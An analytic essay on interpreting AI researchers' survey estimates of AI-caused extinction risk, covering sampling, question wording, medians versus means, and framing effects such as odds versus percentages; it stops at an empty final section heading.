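# How to turn AI researchers' survey answers about extinction into a credence of one's own

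## The surveys and the idea of deferring to them

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Most of the questions are about when machines will be able to do particular tasks, such as writing a good school essay or doing the work of a surgeon. In a few others, AI Impacts asks how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction or something about as bad. The typical answer was about 5% in the first three rounds. In the fourth, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it was reportedly 10%.

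A reader who thinks that AI researchers understand this subject better than she does may want to take a probability from them. If she looks up the surveys, she will find 5%, 9%, 10%, 14.4%, 16.2%, 18% and 19.4%. Each is a correct report of what AI researchers answered, and all but the 18% come from a single questionnaire in October 2023. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania, who is in the same position, asks what a non-expert can do with the 2024 answers. He writes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that the field does not have one on this question.

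Philosophers call the reader's plan modest epistemology, the view that on a disputed question a person should adopt the opinion of the relevant experts, or move most of the way to it, regardless of his or her own reasoning. To defer is to set one's own probability by a probability that someone else has stated. People do this constantly. A surgeon tells a patient that one in twenty operations of this kind leads to a complication, and the patient, who could not check the figure, takes 5% as his own estimate and decides on that basis. A commuter hears that the chance of rain is 70% and takes an umbrella, although the sky looked clear at breakfast. She does not average 70% with her own impression, because the forecaster has seen the clear sky too, along with radar images and pressure readings that she never looks at. If she lowered the figure because of the clear sky, she would be counting that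 observation twice.

Applied to AI, modesty means that the reader sets aside how persuasive she finds the arguments for or against catastrophe and settles at or near the researchers' figure. This is harder than deferring to a weather forecaster, who gives one number and learns by evening whether it rained. After some years, anybody can check how often rain followed a forecast of 70%. The researchers have given thousands of numbers, from 0 to 100%, about an event that has never happened. Before deciding how far to move toward their figure, the reader must find out which question they answered, consider who they were, and combine their many answers into one. Whether modesty is good advice in a case like this is also open to dispute.

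### Credences, medians, means and odds

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. A respondent who answers "5%" to a question about extinction is stating a credence, and the reader wants to form her own.

Credences can also be expressed as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p). At 5% the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. At 10% they are 1 to 9, and at 50% they are even. The same five-point increase in probability can change the odds by very different amounts. Going from 5% to 10% slightly more than doubles them, while going from 50% to 55% raises them by about a fifth. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log odds, turns these ratios into distances along a line. It is −2.94 at 5%, −2.20 at 10% and 0 at 50%.

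Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, the middle answer when they are listed in order, is 5%. The mean, or average, is 15.4%. If the highest answer were 90% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 21.4% and the median would stay at 5%. The real answers to the extinction questions are similarly lopsided, with many small numbers and a tail of large ones, so the mean is well above the median in every round for which both are known.

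Neither figure shows how much the respondents' answers differ. Statisticians often use the quartiles for that. A quarter of the answers lie at or below the lower quartile (the 25th percentile), and a quarter lie at or above the upper quartile (the 75th percentile). The distance between the two is the interquartile range. In the panel of five, the quartiles are 1% and 10%, so the interquartile range is nine percentage points.

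### Whom AI Impacts invited, and how many answered

In 2016 the survey went to researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (about 21%) answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results, and the questionnaire became the template for later surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the next round as a rerun, with almost all the same questions and participants drawn from the same two conferences.

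*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the fullest account of the two middle rounds. It was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August. AI Impacts sent it to a randomly chosen half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because it had agreed to share the addresses equally with another survey. The 2022 survey received 738 responses, a rate of 17%.

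In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues: the International Conference on Learning Representations, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team collected about 21,800 names of people who had published at one of the six venues in 2022 and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, 18,459 of which worked. Between 5 and 24 October, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. The 2023 figures still seem comparable with those of 2022 despite the change of venues, because 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this subset held much the same opinions as the whole.

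The fourth round, in December 2024, went to people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents for the analysis. Its own announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also lists the respondent numbers of the three earlier rounds. Between 79% and 90% of the people invited did not answer, depending on the year, and whether those who did are typical of the field is a separate question.

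To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts put most questions to random subsets of respondents, and it varied the wording between subsets where it suspected that wording might matter. A figure from the survey of 2,778 people can therefore rest on 655 answers. AI Impacts registered its plan for the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance, and tested the new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project.

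Grace and colleagues think that familiarity with AI and its past pace puts AI researchers in a good position to make educated guesses about its future. But they also point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape what AI does. They offer the answers as one piece of evidence among several, whereas a reader who defers to the survey out of modesty would give them more weight.

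### What the questions said

Four questions in the survey touch on extinction. One of them depends on AI Impacts' own term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the questionnaire defines as existing once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to disregard aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

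The long-run impact question uses that definition and asks respondents to assume "that HLMI will at some point exist." They then say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", for which the questionnaire gives fast-growing human flourishing as an example, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them are a neutral outcome and two milder ones, "on balance good" and "on balance bad". The figure that people quote is the percentage a respondent gives to "extremely bad".

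The general extinction question has no such preamble and no list of outcomes. Respondents write in how likely they think it is that progress in AI will lead either to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control question keeps the same outcome but narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year question, which AI Impacts added in 2023, repeats the general question with a deadline, "within the next 100 years".

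So the long-run impact question assumes that HLMI exists, and the other three do not. This matters to anyone who wants to adopt a figure from the surveys. Suppose a researcher thinks it 80% likely that HLMI will ever exist and, if it does, gives a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Her credence that HLMI will lead to an extremely bad outcome is then 0.8 × 5%, or 4%, and any risk she sees from weaker systems adds to that. Respondents to the general question report only the total, and they may not have calculated it this way.

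None of the four questions is about extinction alone. The long-run impact question gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the other three ask about extinction or a lasting and severe loss of human power. A respondent who expects people to survive under the permanent rule of machines could answer 30% to the general question and still think extinction very unlikely. Portfolio also notes that the 2024 figures do not give the researchers' probability that humanity will die out. Here, "extinction-level outcome" refers to what all four questions ask about, including outcomes that people survive.

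Grace explains in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's method that the survey asks about extinction-like outcomes with these four questions, two per person. In 2023 every respondent got the long-run impact question and then one of the other three, chosen at random. About half of the sample got the general question, and about a quarter each got the loss-of-control and hundred-year versions. Because the wording was assigned at random, the groups should differ systematically only in the wording they saw.

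### The answers

The table gives the results for each round and question. The 2016 row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2022 and 2023 rows from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 rows from press reports and commentary on the fourth survey. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Question | Answers | Median (quartiles where known) | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
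| 2016 | Long-run impact: "extremely bad" | up to 352 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Long-run impact: "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | General extinction question | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Loss of control | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | Long-run impact: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | General extinction question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
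| 2023 | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| 2024 | General extinction question | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | All three extinction questions together | 1,489 | 10% (1% to 25%) | 18.2% | 51% |

In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. The median for extremely good had fallen to 10% by 2022 and was still 10% in 2023, while the median for extremely bad stayed at 5% in both surveys. This is the source of the familiar 5% figure, which is probably well known partly because it didn't change over those seven years.

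The medians held steady between 2022 and 2023, but the mean answer for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes a probability of 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for "extremely good" outcomes also fell. Grace and colleagues describe this as a slight shift away from extreme outcomes in both directions.

The 2023 answers to the long-run impact question also show why it matters whether one is reading medians or means. From best outcome to worst, the medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the means were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%. The means add up to 100%, as they must when each respondent's five figures do, but the medians add up to only 75% because each is the middle of a separate ranking of answers. The five medians together need not describe any one respondent's opinion.

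In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Overall, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. If there are separate camps that expect paradise and extinction, they are a minority.

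The three direct questions produced medians of 5%, 10% and 5% in 2023 and means of 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4%. The loss-of-control question drew the highest figures, although losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. The wording of the questions may explain this. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent. Because the answers are also close to the "extremely bad" answers, they suggest that respondents who imagined extremely bad outcomes were mostly imagining extinction or disempowerment. That is a reasonable reading of the medians, but the means fit it less well, since the mean "extremely bad" answer was 9% and the mean answer to the first direct question was 16.2%.

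In the journal article, Grace and colleagues describe the last column of figures in two different ways. The abstract gives them as the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, but the section on extinction gives the same shares, 47%, 51% and 41%, as people who gave a chance greater than 10%. Only the abstract's description fits the medians. If 51% of respondents had answered more than 10% to the loss-of-control question, its median would be above 10%, but it is exactly 10%. The difference matters because 10% is a round number that many people choose.

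Many references to the 2023 survey trace back to the January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which was later published in a journal under the same title. The preprint reports only the 2023 survey, whereas the journal version reports 2022 and 2023 side by side. Their extinction results agree to within rounding. The share of respondents who gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance ranges from 37.8% to 51.4% in the preprint and from 38% to 51% in the journal. The preprint reports that all but four of 39 tasks have at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, but it lists six exceptions, and the journal version corrects the count to six. Either version can be used for the extinction results, but the journal version is preferable because it was peer reviewed.

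### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts fielded the fourth survey about fourteen months after the third and published it in September 2026, when the answers were about 21 months old. General readers have seen the results mostly through the press. According to Portfolio, respondents to the general extinction question gave a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from 5% the year before. Across all 1,489 answers to the three wordings, the mean was 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more.

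The Czech technology site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a mean of 18%, a median of 10% and 1,489 respondents, as though all of them had answered one question. The rounded mean and the median are the same either way, but the error could lead someone to compare the 1,489 with the 1,321 people who answered the general question in 2023 and mistakenly conclude that the later estimate came from a larger sample.

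Hanania adds that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. The second figure agrees with Portfolio's report that 26% answered 25% or more, which suggests that both describe the same pooled answers. The quartiles are 24 percentage points apart. In odds, they are 1 to 99 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 33, though neither is an extreme answer within the group.

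The familiar "five percent", then, describes the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Someone who writes today that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% is quoting answers from October 2023 or earlier, and should give the date. The older figures remain in wide use all the same. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper of November 2026, put the general extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers and took the 1,321 human answers of 2023 as its point of comparison. (The models' median was 10%, with the middle 90% of their estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the researchers.)

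Respondents in 2024 also expected HLMI sooner. Assuming science continues without major disruption, the pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (Portfolio gives 2059 for 2022, which was the figure before small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it by a year.) The two sets of medians, for extinction and for HLMI dates, do not show that the people who moved their dates earlier also raised their estimates of the danger.

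The 2024 respondents agreed less about how to respond. When AI Impacts asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. Respondents agreed far more about research meant to reduce the risks of AI, which 72% wanted society to prioritize more than it does, up from 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

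### Other figures the reader will meet

Grace and colleagues list several surveys besides those by AI Impacts, and the results differ a good deal. In 2019 another team asked 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML a question close to the long-run impact question, and found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. However, that team had altered the definition of HLMI, which limits the comparison. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% that AI will cause humanity to go extinct by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, gave 0.38%.

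A researcher can put 10% on catastrophe and still name disinformation as his main worry about AI. The probability estimates are therefore compatible with a study, mentioned in Portfolio, of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The 2024 respondents to AI Impacts showed a similar pattern when they rated scenarios for the next thirty years. The spread of false information was a substantial or extreme concern for 83% of them, compared with 46% for a powerful AI whose goals someone has set wrongly.

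The general extinction question has become fairly standard, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers put an adapted version of the question to the audience. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The paper points out that people who attend an event on existential risk are self-selected, and the organisers had also changed the wording and offered bands instead of letting people give any number. Nobody would propose deferring to that audience, though it was asked much the same question that AI Impacts had put to the researchers.

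Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey of AI researchers from November 2026, which is newer than the December 2024 round. More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The 2024 respondents were almost evenly divided on the pace of AI development, but they answered a different question, and AI progressed rapidly in the nearly two years between the surveys.

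## How the wording of the question changes the answer

An event must be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. Someone who gives himself a 3% chance of dying in a road accident next year, for example, must put his total chance of dying next year at 3% or more. The events in AI Impacts' four extinction questions overlap in the same way. The survey randomly assigned respondents to the wordings, so apart from chance differences between the groups, their answers should have been consistent with each other, but in 2023 they were not.

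### Narrower events with higher probabilities

Respondents gave lower figures for the general question (median 5%, mean 16.2%) than for the loss-of-control question (median 10%, mean 19.4%). Coherent respondents would have done the opposite, because the general question also counts futures that the loss-of-control question leaves out, such as a plague that someone designs with an obedient AI system.

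The 3.2-point gap between the means for the two questions is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues report standard deviations of 23 and 26 percentage points. With 1,321 and 661 answers, the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 means, 15.7% and 20.5%, differ in the same direction, but with only about 150 answers to each question, that gap on its own could have been due to chance.

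The medians make the conflict look worse than it is. In 2023, at least half of those who got the general question answered 5% or less, and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most 3% answered anything in between. The median can therefore hardly be anything except 5% or 10%, and it jumps to 10% once a majority answers 10% or more. On the loss-of-control question 51% did, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

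Something similar probably explains the rise in the median between 2023 and 2024. Pooling the three direct questions of 2023, weighted by the number of answers, gives a mean of 16.6%, with 46.5% of respondents at 10% or more. In 2024 the mean was 18.2%, with 51% at 10% or more. The median jumped from one round number to another, 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by less than two points, so the jump doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried in fourteen months.

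Adding a hundred-year deadline to the question should lower the answer, and it did, from a mean of 16.2% to 14.4%. But the drop is small. Taken literally, the two means place almost nine tenths of the total risk within the next century. Researchers may believe that any danger will come fairly soon, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

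### The question that assumes HLMI

Answers to the long-run impact question conflict more sharply with answers to the general question, and this time the same people answered both. The mean was 9% for "extremely bad" on the long-run impact question and 16.2% on the general question.

A respondent's overall probability of catastrophe must be a weighted average of her probability if HLMI comes and her probability if it never does. Suppose she thinks HLMI is 80% likely and gives a 9% chance of catastrophe if it comes. To reach 16.2% overall, she would need to give a 45% chance of catastrophe if HLMI never comes, since 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 45% = 16.2%. She would have to believe that AI too weak to replace human workers is five times as dangerous as AI that beats them at everything, which hardly anyone believes.

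A more charitable reading is that part of the gap comes from a difference in meaning. The general question covers "permanent and severe disempowerment", and a respondent who imagines people living comfortably under the rule of machines may have counted that future as "on balance bad", which received 18% on average. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and mentions written comments about catastrophes other than extinction. But if this reading is right, a reader who adopts 16.2% is assigning it to something that many respondents would not call extremely bad.

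Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that some of them tell respondents to assume HLMI, which not every researcher takes for granted, and that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. The long-run impact question makes that assumption but produced the lowest mean of the four, when it should have produced the highest if the assumption inflated the answers. His objection still applies when people quote the answer without the assumption, because respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever exist would then want to lower their figure.

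Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the survey and regretted it, complains that it leaves out the mechanism by which extinction would happen. Of the four wordings, the loss-of-control question comes closest to giving one, and it drew the highest answers. More detail would therefore not necessarily have lowered the estimates, but it would have made clear what respondents were estimating, which seems to be the stronger part of his complaint.

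### Why listing alternatives lowers a probability

Adding a cause to an event can make it seem more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The estimates for the Polish scenario were more than three times as high, although it was only one of the ways in which relations could break down. Naming "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause of extinction may similarly raise respondents' estimates by giving them a story.

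Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general account of such cases in *Support Theory*. On their account, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind in its favour, and the judged probability of A against the alternative B is

P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

People usually give a broad description a lower probability than the total they give its parts, because spelling out the parts reminds them of possibilities they had passed over. In one of the experiments, students estimated that 58% of deaths were due to natural causes. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

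Suppose extinction-level outcomes have a support of 1 for some respondent. The general question has one alternative, that no such outcome happens, and if its support is 5, the judged probability is 1/6, or about 17%. The long-run impact question has four alternatives, from human flourishing to a merely bad outcome, and each brings its own reasons to mind. If their combined support is 10, the judged probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%, even though the support for extinction-level outcomes is still 1. These supports are invented, and the resulting probabilities happen to be near the two real means. The example shows that an unchanged opinion could produce both answers, but it is not evidence that one did.

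Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose a simpler mechanism called partition dependence. People asked to divide probability among a list of options start from equal shares and adjust too little. They start from 20% each when there are five outcomes, and from 50% when the only options are that something happens or doesn't. Four of the five mean answers to the long-run impact question are within nine percentage points of 20%. Partition dependence would raise the answers to both questions, and raise those to the general question more, which fits the data. It also implies that even 9% may be higher than what respondents would say after more careful thought. AI Impacts could test this by giving some respondents a list of three outcomes and others a list of ten, and seeing whether the probability given to "extremely bad" changes.

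### Seventeen years or thirty-four, tasks or occupations

The daily work of most AI researchers has little to do with extinction. They should be more familiar with the question of when machines will be able to do a given job, but wording affects their answers to that question too.

AI Impacts randomly split its respondents into two halves. One half gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years for respondents who gave years, and after 34 years for those who gave probabilities. Both halves were estimating the same thing, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate. They weight the halves equally to get the published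 date of 2047.

The two formats gave forecasts 17 years apart, a wider gap than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The movement is still real, since even the format with the longer forecast gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Comparing rounds that used the same wording can be sound even if the answers themselves are unreliable.

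The wording made a far greater difference when AI Impacts replaced tasks with occupations. It told some respondents that an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked when that would be true of all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation. The dates for full automation should then be no later than those for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet the forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The gap was larger in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164.

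Grace and colleagues call this finding surprising and offer several possible causes. Only the HLMI respondents read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation respondents first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go, which may have made them think of the hard cases. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although AI Impacts had told them to consider only feasibility. Any of these causes would partly excuse the respondents, but a reader still couldn't tell which date AI researchers believe in.

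AI Impacts also asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it, which gives a third way to estimate a date. If progress continued at that pace, the median wait would be 19 years, close to the 24 years of the combined HLMI forecast and far below the 93 years for occupations.

Wording does not always change the answer. In 2023 AI Impacts asked a group of researchers how much society should prioritize AI safety research, with five choices from "much less" to "much more". Half saw the old definition of AI safety research, and half saw one with an extra example about bias in AI models. The two halves' answers did not differ measurably. Researchers seem to be steadier when they say which way they lean than when they give numbers for events they have never seen.

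### Percentages and odds

A survey of the public found a much larger shift than any of these. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on existential risks. According to Williams, who wrote about it with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part, and the institute put some of the same questions to college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

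When the graduates gave the risk of extinction as a percentage, their median was 5%. The institute also had graduates answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median was then 1 in 15 million, a fiftieth of the lightning risk. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000.

The 5% is the same as the median of the AI researchers in 2023. In another sample of the public, Rethink Priorities (2024) found that Americans' most common estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. So when people with no special knowledge of AI answer in percentages, their numbers fall in the same range as the experts'. This does not show that the researchers' answers are worthless, since two people can give the same figure for different reasons. But the reader defers to researchers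 because they know things she does not, and there is no sign of that knowledge in the median.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it is not clear which moved the answers. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one commenter suspects the format, because people see odds when they read about lotteries and percentages when they read about elections, so "0.1%" feels like a low estimate and "1 in 1,000" like a high one. Another suspects the examples, and suggests giving some people percentages with lightning deaths among the examples, and others odds with coin flips and dice. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, says the size of the effect surprised the team. The employee expects that it was smaller among the tournament's experts, because most already had opinions on the subject, and among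 superforecasters, because they are used to thinking in probabilities. That is reasonable, but a third commenter replies that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude can still be enormous.

### Grace's four replies

If researchers answer as the graduates did, "5%" could stand for a probability thousands of times lower. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives four reasons to think this is not a serious problem.

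The graduates' median answer was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5. The difference suggests that many of the graduates had no number in mind until they saw the question.

Grace accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% would be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. She says, correctly, that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean. A quarter of the 2024 respondents answered 1% or less, and replacing all those answers with zero would lower the mean of 18.2% by at most a quarter of a point. But the change would matter a great deal to anyone who averages log odds. If a quarter of the respondents moved from 1% to 0.0001%, the resulting odds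 would fall by a factor of ten.

Her next argument concerns the people who gave high answers. If 5% really means less than 1%, she asks, what do 10% and 50% mean? Nearly half of the respondents to the general question in 2023 gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny probabilities. This is the most persuasive of the four replies. Some answers of 50% may express ignorance, but it is hard to explain the whole upper half of the distribution that way. However, she assumes that each respondent already had a belief, which the percentage reported either accurately or inaccurately. If the format of the question helps to create the belief, a person who writes 10% on one form might well write 1 in 10,000 on the other without misreporting anything.

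Grace also notes that, to her knowledge, the effect has been observed only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be better. The lightning example may have lowered the graduates' answers, just as the percentage format may have raised other people's. Checking forecasts against events is unlikely to settle the matter. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Taleb and Tetlock, who wrote in 2013 that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament that tests probability judgments below 1%. It would take far too long for enough such unlikely events to happen.

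*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an independent reason to distrust the figure of 1 in 15 million. An argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely may contain a mistake, and if the chance of a mistake is much larger than the probability the argument yields, that probability is suspect. Suppose someone is 99% sure of his reasons for thinking AI harmless, and would put the risk at 1% if those reasons were wrong. His overall estimate of the risk should then be at least 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which is 1,500 times the answer graduates gave in odds. To hold a credence of 1 in 15 million, he would need to be surer of his reasoning than is usually justified, on a subject where specialists disagree.

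Grace's last argument is that researchers who have given the subject a lot of thought give similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who haven't. If encountering other improbable events made people cut their estimates, these researchers should give lower ones, since they would have had time to come across some. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% on the extinction questions for respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% for those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little".

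The preprint also contains a more dramatic comparison, but it is too unreliable to use. One table shows 71% of the more thoughtful group giving an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of the less thoughtful group. Another table puts the median for that outcome at 5% in both groups. The median could not be 5% if 71% of a group answered above 10%, so one of the tables must be wrong. The medians fit the rest of the survey better.

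The smaller difference is enough for Grace's purpose of showing that more thought does not lower people's estimates, but it is still weak evidence. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think a lot about a danger because they already find it alarming. Thinking about AI also gives people little practice with rare events. The superforecasters, who have some practice in forecasting, gave a median of 0.38% in the institute's tournament, well below the AI researchers' figure and tens of thousands of times the graduates' 1 in 15 million.

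Together, the replies make it unlikely that the researchers' median would fall by six orders of magnitude if AI Impacts asked for odds, but they do not rule out a fall of one or two.

### What a researcher may mean by "5%"

A surgeon's 5% complication rate comes from counting operations and complications, but nobody has counted anything that would produce a rate for extinction by AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reviews the kinds of past events that people have tried to base an estimate on, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, and concludes that none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts did not ask them to show their reasoning.

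A respondent with no frequency data to consult may choose a number that expresses an attitude. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, studied surveys in which suspiciously many people answered exactly 50%. They argued that many of these people were using "fifty-fifty" as a figure of speech for having no idea, rather than claiming that the event would happen half the time. Five percent could be a figure of speech as well. Someone who thinks extinction improbable, but does not want to be seen to dismiss it, may find 0% arrogant and 1% a little glib, and so answer 5% to mean "I doubt it, but I cannot rule it out".

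Several features of the answers fit the reading that 5% is a figure of speech rather than a calculated risk. The median was 5% whether the question asked about extinction-level outcomes at any time or only within a hundred years. It was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although researchers in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than before. In 2023 it was 5% among respondents in both industry and universities. A calculated risk would probably have varied with at least some of these differences.

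Researchers who answered 5% may have meant only "I cannot rule it out", but their answers are still informative. They could have chosen 0% or 1%, as many people did, so writing 5% set them apart from colleagues who thought the risk negligible. Their answers are therefore evidence of how they rank the risk relative to those colleagues, even if they are weak evidence of its size. It may not be justified to multiply the 5% by a number of lives, because if they meant "I cannot rule it out", the figure was a conventional way of expressing polite doubt.

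### Asking without mentioning extinction

All four of AI Impacts' questions mention extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, in a survey published in 2025. This appears to be the study of more than 4,000 researchers that Portfolio cites, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

That result is compatible with a median of 5% or 10%, because people answer an open question with whatever is foremost in their minds, and a danger they consider 5% likely and several decades away seldom is. The 3% is good evidence that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but weak evidence of the probability they would give if asked.

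Researchers who have worked out their own probability of extinction are likely to think about it unprompted now and then. A probability that someone forms when a questionnaire asks for it is less settled, so format and wording can affect it more. In the 2023 survey, only 10% of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs.

Grace has criticised the method of O'Donovan and colleagues. According to AI Impacts, their survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for its own 2023 survey, left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and chose whom to invite in a way that outsiders cannot check. AI Impacts runs the competing survey, but these criticisms are about procedure and do not depend on its opinion of its own work. They make the 3% less exact, but correcting for them would hardly turn it into a majority.

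Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six percent agreed and 64% disagreed. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could honestly give either answer, depending on how likely they think something must be to count as plausible.

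### Three ways to use the figures

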